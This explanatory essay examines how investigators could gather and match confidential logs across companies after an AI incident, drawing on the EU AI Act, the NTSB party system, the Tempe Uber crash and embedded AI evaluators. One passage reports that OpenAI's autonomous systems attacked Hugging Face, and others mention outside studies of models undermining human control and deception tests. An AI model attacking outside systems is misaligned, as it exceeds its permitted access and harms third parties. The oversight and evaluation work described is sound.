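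The Act classifies systems by purpose, so the companies would have the same duties whether the overcharge was $12,000 or $12 million.

If all four systems were somehow high-risk, the Act would stop the stock company from deleting its entry after 30 days, so the entry would still exist if the buyer complained on day 45. An authority could also ask to see it. But the stock company could comply without recording the unit of count if it reasonably judged that the unit wasn't relevant to risk or monitoring. The four companies' reference numbers would also still be unrelated.

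### Standards and guidance

Technical standards could supply some of the missing detail. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. This gives companies a strong reason to adopt the same methods, even though the standard is voluntary.

The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for a standard on logging. A related international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, describes logging capabilities for AI systems and a common model for information about events. Such a model could make two companies' log entries easier to compare, but it wouldn't by itself give a job application the same identifier in both companies' logs.

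Some products may have different logging rules. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit several of the Act's duties, including those on logging and retention, where a product law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. Machinery has moved out of the Act's main rules, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. If an incident involved both a factory robot and an AI system that assigns workers to shifts, investigators might therefore have to combine logs kept under two laws.

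The Commission's guidance is also unfinished. The Act required guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), and Latvijas Banka still listed it as a draft after the Omnibus. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* also reports new draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. These could help classify the scheduling agent.

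In its 2025 Omnibus proposal, the European Commission listed further guidelines it was preparing, including some on responsibilities along the AI value chain. Those guidelines would be a natural place to recommend that suppliers record a shared identifier.

### Flexible logs or common fields

There are good reasons to leave the contents of logs unspecified. A system that reads X-rays and one that scores CVs have few events in common, and a list of fields written in 2024 might not suit the agents of 2028. Logs can also contain personal data, and a long list of compulsory fields for hiring systems would make companies store details about every applicant, including the many who never complain. If the list included a permanent identifier for each person, anyone who obtained several companies' logs could combine them into a profile.

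However, this flexibility means that all three hiring companies could comply fully and still leave an investigator with records that can't be matched with one another, so the applicant would still not know why they never got an interview.

The objections are much weaker for a shared identifier than for a long list of fields. The employer could create a random reference for each application and send it to all three companies, which would record it beside their own numbers. The reference would work for any kind of event and reveal nothing about the applicant by itself. Because each application would get a new one, the companies couldn't use it to follow someone from one employer to the next. A thief who stole all three logs could combine them more easily, so access controls would still matter. The employer is well placed to introduce the reference because it can require it in its contract with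 each company.

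## How investigators obtain and combine confidential records

After an air crash, the airline, the aircraft maker and the engine maker may each hold part of the explanation and expect a lawsuit. Investigators still usually obtain their records, because the law gives them access and the inquiry aims to prevent another accident, not to decide who should pay.

### Annex 13 and the party system

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation, sets the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed or built, and the operator's home country, can each appoint a representative with access to the evidence. The lead country should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and a final report within a year if possible.

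In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents and the most significant road, rail, marine and pipeline accidents. According to NTSB's *The Party System*, the agency has about 400 employees and handles about 2,500 cases a year. The agency manages this workload partly by making the companies involved "parties" to the investigation, so that their engineers can help establish the facts.

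The NTSB chooses the parties, except that the aviation regulator joins every air investigation by law. The NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative* sets out the conditions for taking part. A party must have technical knowledge that the investigators need, and it can't withhold relevant information. It can't send lawyers, insurers or anyone who represents claimants. A party's staff work in groups, each led by an NTSB investigator, and sign the group's notes or record their objections. They can't pass information to colleagues outside the investigation without permission, and a party that breaks the rules can lose that status.

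Investigators also take the aircraft's flight data and cockpit voice recorders, and the NTSB can subpoena records from companies that refuse to hand them over. Companies mark their trade secrets so that the NTSB can consider whether to keep them out of the public file. US law lets the NTSB publish a transcript of cockpit recordings but not the audio.

Parties to an NTSB investigation help only with the facts. They can propose conclusions, but NTSB staff do their own analysis, and the agency's five board members vote on the probable cause (NTSB, 2024). Nobody can use the board's report, including its conclusion about the cause, as evidence in a civil lawsuit for damages. A company that cooperates still takes some risk, because the facts that investigators collected can end up in court.

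### Aligning the records of the Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system, and an Uber employee was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The parties to the investigation were Uber's automated driving division, two Volvo companies and Arizona's transport department.

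NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines records from several sources:

| Record | Source | What investigators learned |
|---|---|---|
| Driving system data | Uber | The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian |
| Control modules | Volvo's equipment in the car | Speed and movement matched Uber's data |
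| Camera facing the operator | Uber | The operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads |
| Tablet for recording problems | Uber | The operator hadn't used it for the last 19 minutes |
| Video-streaming account | Streaming companies, through the police | The operator's account was playing a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. |

Volvo's modules covered only 8 to 15 seconds around the impact, while Uber's data covered the whole trip. Because both recorded the car's movement during those seconds, investigators could match the records without a shared identifier and check Uber's account against equipment that Uber hadn't built.

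The last two records contradicted the operator's statement to investigators that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. The streaming records were held by companies that had nothing to do with the car, not by Uber or Volvo. Investigators knew to look for them because they found the streaming apps on the operator's phone.

Volvo's module had no data on what Volvo's own emergency braking would have done in the crash. That braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo therefore simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. The simulated braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

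Hu and colleagues would need this kind of replay to estimate κ. Its weakness is that Volvo ran the simulation, assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and had an interest in the result.

Twenty months after the crash, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. It listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight of testing among the contributing factors. In a separate criminal case, Arizona prosecutors charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

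### Whether parties influence the inquiry

Letting companies help investigate their own accidents gives them a chance to influence the result. In the Tempe case, NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* lists two people in the group that studied how Uber ran its test programme: an NTSB investigator and Uber's head of system safety. Nobody represented the pedestrian's family, because the rules exclude claimants.

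The final report was very critical of Uber and also criticised Arizona's transport department, so being a party didn't protect either of them. A subtler influence is harder to rule out, because companies know their own systems best and investigators may not think to ask for a record that nobody mentions. When NTSB reviewed its rules in 2012, pilots, airlines, an engine maker and rail unions generally supported the party system, but they took part in it themselves.

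The NTSB limits the problem by taking evidence from several sources, as it did with the two sets of driving data. It can also punish a party. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after a Boeing executive talked to journalists about an open case, in which a panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. Legal powers couldn't get investigators a record of Boeing staff removing the panel at the factory, because nobody had written one.

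### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US Cyber Safety Review Board applied the NTSB's approach to computer security but lacked the NTSB's legal powers. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022 with members from government and industry. The board relied on voluntary cooperation, which it often received. Nearly 80 organisations contributed to its first review, which examined a flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j.

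The US Cyber Safety Review Board's 2024 review of Microsoft showed how much detecting and explaining an intrusion depends on who has logs. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations. The State Department discovered the intrusion through detailed mail logs, which Microsoft then provided only to customers who paid extra. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. But it couldn't establish how the hackers had obtained the key, and Microsoft no longer had logs that might have shown the theft.

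After the intrusion, Microsoft gave more customers the detailed logs and doubled its standard retention period from 90 to 180 days. A voluntary inquiry can publish a blunt report about a powerful company, but it is easier to abolish. In January 2025 the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the board, which was then investigating Chinese intrusions into US phone companies. A department couldn't close the NTSB in the same way, because Congress created it by statute.

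### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine some of their confidential records. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

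The terms decide how much of the evidence reaches the public:

| Assessor | Work | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto the conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months studying whether models try to undermine human control | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
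| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that are only used internally |

METR will also study OpenAI's largest training run of one type, while Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto. This is an improvement on some earlier arrangements. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

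Redactions can still remove most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. It allowed METR to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore know how much was removed, but they have to trust METR's account of what it contained.

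Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes another safeguard, in which an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings.

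Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that the assessors had a narrow scope, could talk freely only to pre-approved employees, and could not read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen their access over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. Transluce likewise describes its own access as not comparable to an employee's.

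None of the published terms gives an assessor access to another company's records, even though harm often involves two companies. OpenAI made its September promise after its autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An assessor at OpenAI might see what the systems were told and what they tried, but Hugging Face would hold the logs of what happened on its own servers. In the order example, an assessor at the company that provided the supplier's AI model might find the text "500 reserved", but would have no right to see the stock company's entry for cartons.

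### How long model providers keep logs

The provider may keep that text only briefly. According to the companies' documentation in mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic normally deleted customers' API prompts and outputs within 30 days, and Google kept those sent to its Gemini API for 55 days. All three had exceptions, such as keeping text longer when they suspected misuse. Some business customers could arrange for the provider to store nothing.

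If the buyer complained on day 45, a provider with a 30-day limit would already have deleted the supplier's prompts, while one with a 55-day limit would keep them for ten more days. The supplier could keep its own copy for longer, but investigators might suspect the supplier itself.

Courts can order companies to keep records they would otherwise delete. In May 2025, a US judge hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers ordered OpenAI to preserve its output logs. The order lasted until September and covered many users who had no connection to the dispute. A narrower order would name the account and the dates, but an investigator can identify those only after working out which provider was involved, and the logs may be gone by then. Aircraft recordings can be lost in the same way. The voice recorder on the Alaska Airlines jet kept only the last two hours of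 audio, and it recorded over the blowout before anyone saved that audio.

### A trusted custodian

The four companies could deposit their records with a custodian in advance, so that investigators would not have to rush to obtain them before the companies deleted them. This arrangement is called escrow when the custodian may release the records only under agreed conditions. For example, the contract might let the custodian release one order's records if the buyer disputes a charge within a year.

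For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR obtained confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about the AI agents each used internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved what METR disclosed publicly about it. To keep such information separate, METR (2026) uses six levels of confidentiality and refers to the most sensitive projects by codename.

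METR compared similar evidence from four companies but didn't join their records of a single event. A custodian for the order would need to join the companies' records of it, so it would learn which companies trade with each other. It would also be an attractive target for thieves, like the market regulators' central store of share orders.

### Keys that need several holders

Encryption can reduce how much companies need to trust a custodian. Each company encrypts its records before depositing them and splits the key among several holders, so that no holder can read the records alone.

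A simple method uses a straight line. Suppose the key is 42. The stock company picks a random slope, say 17, and calculates three points on the line 42 + 17x:

| Holder | x | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stock company | 1 | 59 |
| Custodian | 2 | 76 |
| Arbitrator | 3 | 93 |

Any two holders can find the line. The custodian and the arbitrator subtract 76 from 93 to get the slope, 17, and then subtract twice the slope from 76 to get 42. One share is not enough, because a line through a single point could start anywhere. Real systems use much larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so that one share gives no information about the key.

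With this arrangement, the stock company can't block an investigation, since the other two can open the records without it. But they could also open them improperly. Requiring all three shares would prevent that but give the stock company a veto. The companies would have to choose between these risks before they knew who would be at fault in a dispute.

The custodian also can't check what it is storing. The stock company could deposit an encrypted file of nonsense, and nobody would find out until the holders opened it.

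### Matching trace identifiers privately

Sometimes investigators only need to know whether two companies hold records of the same event. Private set intersection lets the companies find the items their lists have in common without showing each other the rest.

A basic version works for trace identifiers because they are long and usually random. The buyer hashes the trace-id of the disputed order, the stock company hashes every trace-id in its log, and they compare the hashes. If one matches, the stock company discloses that entry and nothing about its other customers.

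This would be unsafe for short order numbers such as P-118, which anyone with the hashes could easily guess. A random 128-bit trace-id has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10¹⁹ years. But this protection requires every byte of the identifier to be random. The new flag in W3C's Trace Context Level 2 guarantees only that the last seven bytes are random. If someone could predict the other nine, trying every remaining value at the same rate would take about 20 hours.

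A hashed list also lets anyone who already knows a trace-id test whether it is there. The supplier saw 0af7, so if it obtained the stock company's list it could check for that order at any time. Stronger versions prevent this by having both companies lock the hashes with secret numbers:

1. The buyer raises its hash, h, to the power of a secret number a, and sends the result to the stock company.
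2. The stock company raises that result to the power of its own secret number, b.
3. The stock company raises each hash on its list to the power b, and the buyer then raises those to the power a.
4. They compare the results. Since (hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ, the same trace-id gives the same value whichever lock came first.

The calculation uses arithmetic that nobody can practically reverse to recover the secret number. A third party that steals one of the lists can't test guesses against it. A participant can still cheat by adding guesses to its own list, so the companies should agree on a maximum list length.

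An empty result is much harder to interpret than a match:

| What the stock company did | Identifiers on its list | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Continued the buyer's trace | 0af7 | Match |
| Restarted the trace and recorded both identifiers | 0af7 and 5c1e | Match |
| Restarted the trace without recording the old identifier | 5c1e | No match |
| Deleted the entry before the comparison | None for this order | No match |
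| Left the entry off the list | None for this order | No match |

The buyer would also get no match from a company that had nothing to do with the order, so an investigator shouldn't treat an empty result as evidence that a company wasn't involved unless they know how that company handles traces. The buyer has to know which companies to ask. A custodian could help by comparing the disputed order with lists from many companies, but only those that had agreed to take part.

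### Calculating with records that nobody shares

Secure joint computation lets organisations calculate a result from their combined records while keeping the records secret. Each organisation splits every value into random parts and sends the parts to different computers. For example, 500 could become 812, 77 and −389. No computer can recover the original value from its own part, but together the computers can add, compare and match values and reveal only the final answer.

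Researchers in Estonia used this method in 2015 to find out whether students who worked were less likely to graduate on time. The tax authority had the employment records and the education ministry had the study records. The researchers linked about ten million tax records with half a million education records on computers run by two government bodies and the company Cybernetica, and no single organisation could read the joined records. They found no connection between working and late graduation.

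The study could link the records because both databases identified the same people consistently. The four companies would first need a consistent way to identify orders. They could then compute, for instance, how many of the stock company's customers had received exactly twelve times what they ordered, without revealing who those customers were.

Joint computation can't correct what the companies enter, so a private check of the order's quantities would compare 500 with 500 and find no error. For one disputed charge, the stock company could more simply disclose one log entry under a confidentiality agreement. Joint computation is better suited to finding patterns across thousands of orders.

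### Proposals for AI incident investigators

No organisation yet investigates AI incidents with powers like the NTSB's. In 2025, Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan proposed a framework for analysing incidents involving AI agents. They argued that public information is rarely enough, because it leaves out material such as an agent's reasoning and browsing history. They recommended that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request.

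The framework separates causes in the system itself, such as its training data, from causes in its surroundings and from mistakes in how the agent understood its task. At least two of these kinds of cause were present in the order. The stock company's reply didn't include a unit, and the supplier's agent took "500 reserved" to mean single items. An investigator would need the tool's documentation to find the first and the agent's log to find the second.

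New laws deal mostly with reporting. A California law passed in 2025 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and Article 73 of the EU AI Act will require reports about high-risk systems. A developer reports what it knows, which may not include anything from the other companies involved.

More recent commitments rely on access that companies grant voluntarily. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Transluce investigates incidents itself, but as a nonprofit it can't compel a company to hand over records. An assessor inside one company could at least tell an investigator which records exist there and how soon the company will delete them.

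A body modelled on the NTSB could name all four companies in the order as parties and require each to produce its log. It would have to choose which cases to take. The NTSB already has about six cases a year for each employee, and companies' agents may make millions of transactions a day. The body would probably not investigate an $11,000 overcharge unless it knew that the same tool had misled hundreds of other customers.
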